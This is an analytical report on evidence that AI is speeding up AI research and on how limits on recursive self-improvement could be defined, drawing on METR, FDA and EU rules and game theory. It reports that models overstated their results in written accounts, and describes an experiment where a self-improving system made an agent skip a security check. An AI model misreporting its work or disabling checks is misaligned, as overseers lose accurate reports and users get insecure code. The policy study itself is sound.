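Anthropic's agents have also done well on the larger problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and ran every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did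 not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the person had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had made the better suggestion. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

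Because Anthropic had picked moments when the person went wrong, even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of winning. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held generally, the model would beat the researcher overall only if people were going wrong at more than about two thirds of such moments, since

$$0.64w + 0.20(1-w) > 0.5$$

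requires a share $w$ of flawed moments above 68%. The second set does at least suggest that the judge was not simply favouring its own kind. The improvement over five months is real evidence that models are getting better at research decisions, but the test does not show that they make better ones than people do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these figures come from a company with a commercial interest in them. The most direct outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used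 to make models), headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

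METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If those figures are right, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate.

The 80% figure is less certain than the acceleration. Progress can also speed up because people have a good idea, as it did recently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It has not published its reasons for attributing so much of the present speed to AI.

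Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to hold back anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR could say it had found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but could not publish the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

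There are some reasons to trust that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also explains that outsiders could have missed the acceleration because the released models alone are compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate. Newer models that Anthropic had kept for internal use do not fit that account.

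Anthropic also seems to have been more cautious in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference from two is tiny as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling due to AI, so the company had a reason to prefer a number below two. It also had a reason to prefer a high number, because it had shares to sell.

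### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, the loss over $N$ tokens is

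$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published prediction scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5, although he knew they would show competitors where OpenAI stood. A perfect predictor would score zero. He argues that skill at prediction underlies most of what modern AI can do, and that other techniques mainly make use of it.

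In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity ($e^{\ell}$) fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. The steeper line covers only about nine months.

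The data do not show why the loss fell faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research arriving together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but anyone who credits AI with the acceleration needs a reason to reject it.

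The measure has other weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, which a pretrained model's loss does not reflect. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning and includes Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

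The sharp break does not appear in broader capability indexes either. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that some models gain more than others from using extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the curve is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

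### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

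The last figure is more consistent with Anthropic's 90% than it seems. An engineer who tells an AI what to change and sends the work back twice has steered a change that the AI wrote, so both companies could be describing similar ways of working. They disagree more substantially about speed. They use different indexes, and Google may have used AI less in research or gained less from it.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This account may be more promotional than the October one, or things may have changed in the weeks between, but the two statements are compatible. If discoveries get harder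 to make, progress would slow without new help, and AI could be what kept it steady. A straight line on a chart therefore does not show that AI contributes little. Measuring AI's contribution requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### Inventing a new method

Tests of original research give the most reason to doubt AI's ability to do AI development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent one.

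The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many capable researchers with the same budget would have failed to match it. Anthropic's 129 moments have the opposite bias, because they began with human mistakes. A fair estimate would need to include unpublished human attempts. The models' written accounts also overstated their results. This matters more for self-improvement than the low scores, because a research process without people would have to rely on such accounts to decide what to try next.

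Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different check. They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects, so there was no answer to copy, and asked the original authors to review the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. A second model with different surrounding software failed in the same ways. Members of the team had recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the outcome harder to explain away (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). Still, two projects are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be strict judges of a rival answer.

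Models do much better when the goal is a numerical score. Vals AI, which tests AI models, gave them 24 hours on one advanced processor, with no internet access, to compress a collection of text as tightly as possible. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, needed 1.2505 bits for each byte of text, less than 1% more than the 1.2435 needed by an existing program called nncp. Its run cost $443. Compressing text well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well, so this task is fairly close to real work on language models. But nncp was already known, so the model may have learned about similar methods during training.

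### Why the figures disagree

The measures differ largely because they track different things. A company can produce far more code without making discoveries much faster, and it can make discoveries faster while people still supply the important ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how far apart the numbers can be inside one company.

She starts from METR's estimate that the overall rate of progress has doubled. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, which originally contributed $a$ and $k$ to the growth rate. If $k$ stays the same while the total doubles, the contribution of algorithms has to rise from $a$ to $2a+k$, a factor of $2+k/a$. If the two contributed equally before, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, they must now be improving 2.5 times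 as fast.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling the rate without extra compute then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the range at about four to nine, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. A tenfold gain in researchers' labour could therefore produce only a twofold gain in progress.

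Staff at Anthropic have informally reported a gain of about twelve times, which is close to the tenfold figure but does not strongly support it. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging such gains. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller gain would be enough.

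On these figures, Anthropic's engineers could contribute 45 times as much code, get perhaps ten times as much research labour done and improve their models twice as fast in the same quarter. Each figure is smaller than the one before because it covers more work that AI has not sped up, as Amdahl's law would suggest. None of the three measures originality, so an agent that tests people's ideas ten times faster can double a company's rate of progress and still fail to produce a paper that experts would accept.

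AI already helps develop AI, at least at Anthropic, and probably makes the work considerably faster, so there is already a process that someone could slow down. It is not yet recursive self-improvement in the sense of an AI system designing its successor alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers reported "signs of life". A rule against fully autonomous development would therefore not forbid anything these three companies have reported doing.

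### What would show that the loop runs without people

OpenAI has come close to automating one part of the self-improvement loop. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, by itself after a fairly vague instruction. But the ability to train a weaker model doesn't necessarily include the ability to make a model better than itself.

More convincing evidence would come from an AI system that chose the research questions, decided which results to trust and trained a successor, all without human correction. Outside evaluators would then have to find that the successor outperformed the original system on new tasks. They would also need to compare models trained with the same amount of computing power, because more computing power can improve a model without any new idea.

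One round of self-improvement would not be enough to show that AI can sustain it without people. The first system might do well by applying ideas that people had published but not yet tried together, and then run out of such ideas. If its successor could repeat the process and gain as much again, AI would be continuing to improve itself without people. A much smaller second gain would support those who expect self-improvement to limit itself.

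For a month, a company could randomly assign some research projects to AI alone and leave the rest to its usual mixture of people and AI. Reviewers would then judge the results without knowing which projects AI had done alone. The difference between the two groups would show how much people still add, which can't be determined from the share of code AI writes or the speed of progress. By repeating the comparison with each new model, the company could see whether the difference was shrinking before it let any system train a successor alone.

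## Whether a limit on learning can be written down and measured

Limiting AI self-improvement requires a rule that separates it from the ordinary learning and research people want to continue. Medical regulators have worked on a smaller version of this problem for years, because software that helps doctors detect disease can keep learning after a hospital buys it.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

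The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some that are only software, before companies may sell them. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from 2019, places algorithms on a spectrum from locked to adaptive. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it might give different results for the same scan in March and April.

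The paper divides adaptation into learning, in which the algorithm determines how to change, and updating, in which the new version goes into use. This gives a regulator a convenient place to intervene, because what an algorithm has learned can't affect a patient until a person or a program installs the update.

In practice, makers have kept their devices locked. Healthcare Dive reported that they were still doing so when the FDA issued new guidance in December 2024, and *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, describes the same general practice. *AEGIS* also reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026.

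China's regulator does not let a device learn while doctors are using it, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The maker has to submit any major change for review. Changing the algorithm normally counts as major, and so does retraining it on new data if the change in performance is statistically significant.

That line can be measured, but where it falls depends on the size of the trial. Suppose retraining raises a device's accuracy from 90% to 92%. A trial with 200 patients for each version would probably not find a significant difference, but one with 5,000 for each very probably would. A maker who wanted to avoid a review would have a reason to run the smaller trial, unless the regulator set the number of patients.

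### Predetermined change control plans

In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA the more flexible option of authorising a device together with a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker states in advance what may change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain, and the August 2025 version keeps them.

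- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make updates, and whether people or software will install them.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks, and how each update will reach users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

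The FDA recommends that a maker's plan for updating a device contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A maker who follows the plan can update the device without a new application, but one who departs from it will generally be selling an illegal product, which the FDA can ask a court to seize.

The FDA guidance describes a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The monitor's plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, but the original might, for example, detect 90% of emergencies, with a margin of 2 percentage points.

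The maker retrains the model and false alarms fall by a third. In a test on $n$ emergencies, the new version detects a share $\hat{s}$. If we treat the original 90% as exact, the maker can be reasonably confident of staying within the margin when

$$\hat{s}-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})}{n}} > 0.88.$$

If the new version detects 89.5% of 2,000 emergencies, the left side is about 88.2% and the update passes. The same detection rate on 1,000 emergencies gives 87.6%, so the update fails for lack of evidence. If an update passes, the maker changes the label, tells the hospitals and installs it without asking the FDA again.

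Suppose a later round of retraining unexpectedly enables the monitor to predict emergencies before they begin, while still detecting them as well as before. If the maker wants to sell it as a device that predicts emergencies, it needs a new authorisation because the plan has no method for testing predictions. This applies even though the plan allowed the retraining and the new ability might save lives. Changing the test can also require a new authorisation. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of some ventilator software makes a planned change but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the agreed one, so it has to apply again.

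The monitor's plan compares every update with the original device rather than the previous version, which stops small losses from adding up. If each update could lose 2 points from the previous version, five updates could take the monitor from 90% to 80%. With the 2-point limit measured from the original, the monitor can never fall below 88%.

The FDA also expects most changes to a plan to need a new review, so the maker cannot rewrite the plan alone. Gong and colleagues want the same protection for self-improving AI.

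*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its makers retrained it and had to meet the same accuracy targets as for the original, with no patient appearing in both the training data and the test. But Fibresolve is a locked device that people retrained, so we can learn little from it about a device that adapts by itself. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that makers set bounds on them, but it calls this an evolving area.

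### The EU's rules on learning after sale

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to a wider range of products. Its high-risk category includes AI that screens job applicants or forms a safety component of a medical device. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on sale and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

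Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a system can keep learning after sale without legally becoming a new system if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Under *Recital 128*, by contrast, a new software architecture or a new purpose can make the product a new system. The European Commission reproduces both texts online.

Article 15(4), in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs may influence the data the systems learn from next. For instance, a recruitment system that learned from the careers of the people it had selected would have no data on how the rejected applicants might have done, so its later data could appear to confirm an early prejudice.

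None of this restrains anyone yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 43's duty to reassess high-risk systems, but that duty has little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. Most systems already on sale by those dates will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason not to improve them.

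*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also does not specify how much detail a provider must give for a change to count as planned. If an assessor accepted "the system will become more accurate" as a description, almost any retraining would count. The paper calls the FDA's plans the most developed model available.

### Why a general model is harder

The FDA and the EU can set bounds on a product's learning because the product has a known purpose. The maker of an intensive care monitor can list the signals the monitor reads, the patients it serves and the errors that matter. A general model has no such purpose. It may draft a contract, repair a program and design an experiment, and an update may make it better at one task and worse at another.

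The monitor's unplanned ability was an exception, and its maker had to go back to the regulator. Developers of general models, however, train them partly hoping for abilities that nobody specified. Requiring an application for each new ability would either stop all development or make the application a formality.

A successor model raises a further difficulty because it is a new product, not a change to an old one. Article 2 of the AI Act, in the text archived by ETO, also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on sale. Both regulators focus on when a product reaches its users, but recursive self-improvement could go through several rounds before then.

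A developer could still submit a change plan for its training process. Without a purpose to refer to, the plan would mainly have to state what the successor must not be able to do, and the developer would have to test for those abilities before using the successor inside the company. The leading companies' safety frameworks already do something like this for a few dangerous abilities, including the ability to do AI research.

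### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies that set levels of AI research ability at which stronger safeguards apply. They revise these policies often, so wording from 2024 or 2025 may no longer be in force.

In March 2025 Anthropic split a single threshold into two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights more strictly against theft and make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, to roughly two years' worth in one year, and it required even stronger security. By October 2026 Anthropic defined the higher threshold as a doubling of progress due to AI.

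OpenAI's 2023 framework treated self-improvement as one part of a model's autonomy. The April 2025 version made it a separate category with two levels. A model would reach "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. That level required stronger security. A model would reach "Critical" if it was a superhuman research agent, or if it led to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

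Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 gave a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The February 2025 version changed the example to a doubling in the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. A separate level covered a model that could do the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost. The framework linked both levels mainly to stronger protection of model weights.

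These are thresholds rather than caps. Of the safeguards described here, only those at OpenAI's Critical level included a stop. The companies also set their thresholds at very different speeds. METR estimates that Anthropic's present pace is about double the old one. That would be close to Anthropic's own threshold and to Google DeepMind's 2025 example, but far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines and don't all measure progress in the same way.

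Thresholds based on a job are no easier to apply. A model that did 95% of a junior researcher's tasks very well but could not do the rest would not "fully automate" the job, though it might change the company far more than another junior researcher would. OpenAI's comparison with an engineer avoids this problem, but it depends on researchers judging how much the model helps them, and METR found that they judge this poorly.

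### Computing power

The figure in any rule will be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is. The exact figure matters less than whether the rule measures the right thing, how easily a developer could get round it, and how much harmless work it would stop.

A limit on computing power is the easiest to write. Training a language model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a regulator can work out the total before training starts. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about $6\times10^{24}$ operations.

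The trouble is that developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a limit that starts at $C_0$ has to fall to

$$C_t=\frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

after $t$ years just to hold capability steady. After three years it would be less than 4% of its original level, and before long it would catch ordinary university research. It would also miss much self-modification, including the weight-editing experiment and any change to an agent's memory.

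### Autonomy

A limit on autonomy would more directly address what people fear. Gong and colleagues define "loop closure" as the extent to which a system generates its own tasks, gets feedback, and proposes, selects and applies updates without outside help. Lawmakers could require a person to carry out at least one of these steps.

A company could comply with a loose rule by having somebody press a button at the end. The loop would be nearly as closed as before, and some researchers would still call it recursive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a definition that allows human approval to remain part of the process. But a strict ban on unattended updates would catch harmless work too, such as programs that choose training settings automatically, which have been used for years.

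Pu and colleagues draw a more useful distinction, between ordinary machine learning and recursive self-improvement. In ordinary machine learning, people usually set the inductive bias (the learner's starting assumptions) in advance, and the system learns within it. In recursive self-improvement, the system improves the bias itself and can also revise the procedure for improving it. A rule could therefore let an AI system change what it has learned but not the procedure that governs later changes. The rule would have to let AI propose new procedures for people to adopt, since much ordinary AI research looks for better ways to train models.

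### The share of research that AI leads

A limit might be set on the share of a company's research and development that AI leads, such as 50%. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. The percentage depends on what the company counts. If AI leads 30 out of 100 projects and those projects use a tenth of the computing power, its share is 30% measured by projects or 10% measured by computing power.

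The figure is also easy to manipulate. The same company could lower the AI share from 30% to 20% by adding 50 trivial projects led by people, without changing what the AI did. It could also name a person as the leader of a project that AI was running. A company that complied honestly might have to take AI off safety research or routine repairs to stay under the limit. The share makes a poor legal limit, but it is worth reporting to a regulator because a rapid rise would be a reason to look more closely.

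### The speed of progress

A limit on speed addresses the worry that AI will improve faster than people can respond. It also covers every route to improvement, including ones nobody has thought of. But METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so an inspector with those data could not tell whether the company had exceeded a limit of 2 times.

Limiting only the acceleration due to AI adds an ambiguity. Suppose a company's progress is 2.5 times as fast as it used to be and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI has then added 1.2 to the original speed of 1, for a total of 2.2. But without AI the speed would have been 1.3, so AI has multiplied it by only about 1.9. The company would exceed a limit of 2 under the first calculation but not the second.

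If the rule ignored the cause of faster progress, a good human idea could put a company in breach, as the introduction of reasoning models might have done. Measuring the speed of progress also takes months of data, and by then the faster progress has already happened. A company could make its progress look slower by keeping its best models out of the tests.

### Human approval of each successor

Requiring a person to approve each successor is more practical, because the requirement is triggered by an event, the decision to use a new model, rather than by an estimate. Experiments can continue until then. How useful the approval is still depends on whether the reviewers understand what they are approving.

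The rule also has to define what counts as a successor. Cursor can produce a new version of Composer about every five hours, or roughly 1,750 a year, and nobody could review them all properly. If small updates were exempt, a company could make enough of them to produce a very different model.

Comparing each update with a fixed original, as in the FDA's example, solves part of this problem. Suppose a model needs approval when its score on an agreed test rises by more than 5%, and each update raises the score by 2%. No update would ever need approval if the company compared it only with the previous version. If the company instead uses the last approved version, the third update needs approval, because $1.02^3$ is about 1.06.

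Reviewers would also need to know how the model was developed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that rewrites both an agent and the method it uses to improve that agent. Some of the test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had issued. In response, the system permanently instructed the agent to skip a standard security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement with a clean set of tests. A reviewer who looked only at those later rounds would not have seen where the fault came from.

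The most workable rule would probably combine approval with a change plan. The developer could make small updates within agreed bounds, measured from the last approved model. A person outside the project would have to approve any larger change, and any change to the tests or the update procedure. The rule would have to cover models used only inside a company, but would not restrict contained experiments. It would still depend on the choice of tests. The monitor's makers happened to notice that it could predict emergencies, but a general model might gain an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

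## Whether rivals would stop: incentives and past research halts

Even a well-drafted limit achieves little if each developer expects the others to ignore it. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed with him within a day. But in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin writes that none of these companies wants to slow down alone. He thinks they see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. He also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. Game theory can help test whether the dilemma is real, and the history of biology offers some evidence about the fatalism.

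### A game with two players

Conitzer imagines two players, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other gains nothing. Each RSI process also does expected damage $r$ to each player. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

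| | B starts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | $1-2r,\ 1-2r$ | $1-r,\ -r$ |
| **A abstains** | $-r,\ 1-r$ | $0,\ 0$ |

If B abstains, A gets $1-r$ by starting and 0 by abstaining. If B starts, A gets $1-2r$ by starting and $-r$ by abstaining. Either way, A does better by $1-r$ if it starts, so it should start whenever $r$ is below 1. The same reasoning applies to B, so both start and each gets $1-2r$. When $r$ is between 1/2 and 1, this is less than zero, and both would have done better to abstain.

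The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when $r$ is between 1/2 and 1. At 0.75, for example, both players start RSI and each loses 0.5. Below 1/2, both gain from RSI and have no reason to prevent it. Above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so abstaining is better whatever the other player does.

This range is narrower than people suggest when they talk of a race. People who expect RSI to be catastrophic put $r$ far above 1. In this version of the game, they need to fear a rational rival only if that rival thinks the danger is smaller.

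### When a second process adds less danger

A second RSI process may add no risk to the first. This would be true if RSI either always ends humanity or never does, no matter who starts it, and nobody yet knows which. Two players who both started would then each get $1-r$ instead of $1-2r$. If $r$ is below 1, both would start and both would gain, so there would be no dilemma at any value of $r$.

Above 1, the game has two equilibria, outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. If both abstain, each gets 0, and a player who started would get less than 0. If both start, a player who stopped would still suffer all the damage but lose the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part and may otherwise settle for a hare.

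Conitzer compares AI developers to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the materials are as bad as they fear, one candle will burn down the house, so neither would light one if the other did not. But someone whose neighbour already has candles burning gains nothing by not lighting their own. Conitzer suggests that the neighbours would end up in this absurd position mainly through habit. They used to light tiny, harmless candles, and they still expected each other to light candles when only large ones were on sale. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead.

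Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between these two. A simple extension, which is not in his paper, sets the damage from two processes at $(1+k)r$, where the second process adds a fraction $k$ of the damage it would do alone. A player gains $1-r$ by starting now if the rival abstains, and $1-kr$ if the rival starts. When $r$ is above $1/(1+k)$, both players are better off if neither starts than if both do.

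| Damage added by the second process | Both gain from RSI | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Abstaining is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it ($k=1$) | $r$ below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | never | above 1 |
| Half of it ($k=0.5$) | $r$ below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| None ($k=0$) | $r$ below 1 | never | above 1 | never |

In every version, the prisoner's dilemma requires $r$ to be below 1, so that a player who started alone would come out ahead.

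### Enforcement, assurance or agreement

An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement, because each player would break it even if certain that the other would keep it. If damage adds up and $r$ is 0.75, a player gains 0.25 by breaking the agreement, so the expected penalty must be larger than 0.25. If inspectors caught only one breach in ten, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 2.5, or two and a half times the whole benefit of RSI.

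In a stag hunt, players need only assurance, because each wants to abstain if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose the second process adds no danger and $r$ is 1.5. A player who starts loses 0.5 whatever the rival does. A player who abstains loses 1.5 if the rival starts and nothing otherwise, so it should abstain if it thinks the chance of the rival starting is below a third. If $r$ is 3, that threshold rises to two thirds. Players who agree that the danger is greater therefore need less trust in each other, and evidence about the danger can partly replace inspections.

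Where abstaining is dominant, the players need only agree about the risk.

Anthropic has said it would probably pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. That makes good sense in a stag hunt, where each company does best by stopping if the others stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that cared only about its own payoff would carry on after the others stopped. Martin calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the companies he describes want assurance that nobody will exploit their restraint. If that assurance would be enough to make them stop, they are in a stag hunt, and inspectors might achieve a good deal even without heavy penalties.

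### What the game leaves out

Conitzer's players are identical, and neither loses anything by coming second, but real companies might. Suppose damage adds up, but a player who abstains while the other starts also loses 1 by falling behind. Abstaining is then dominant only when $r$ is above 2, and values between 1 and 2 produce a stag hunt. Fear of falling behind can therefore lead two players into RSI even though neither would gain by starting it alone. Financial markets add to the pressure. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown. The leader may also have more to lose than the rest, which is a problem for Howard's proposal that only the leader should hold back.

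The players also agree about $r$. If one company instead puts it at 0.4 and the other at 1.2, the first starts. The second then abstains if the damage from two processes adds up, but joins in if a second process adds no danger. Disagreement is more likely to matter when there are more players. If each of five companies independently had a 20% chance of badly underestimating the risk (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did so would be about 67%.

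Finally, the players choose once and openly. If they chose repeatedly, the threat of retaliation could deter cheating. At $r=0.75$ with damage adding up, a player who cheated would gain 0.25 in one round, but once the other player responded by starting too, each would lose 0.5 in every later round. This deterrent works only if the other player discovers the cheating and can still respond. Secret research weakens it, and it disappears if the first successful RSI process permanently decides the contest.

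### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists have halted promising research before, so the fatalists are wrong if they mean that nobody ever stops. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some of the scientists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

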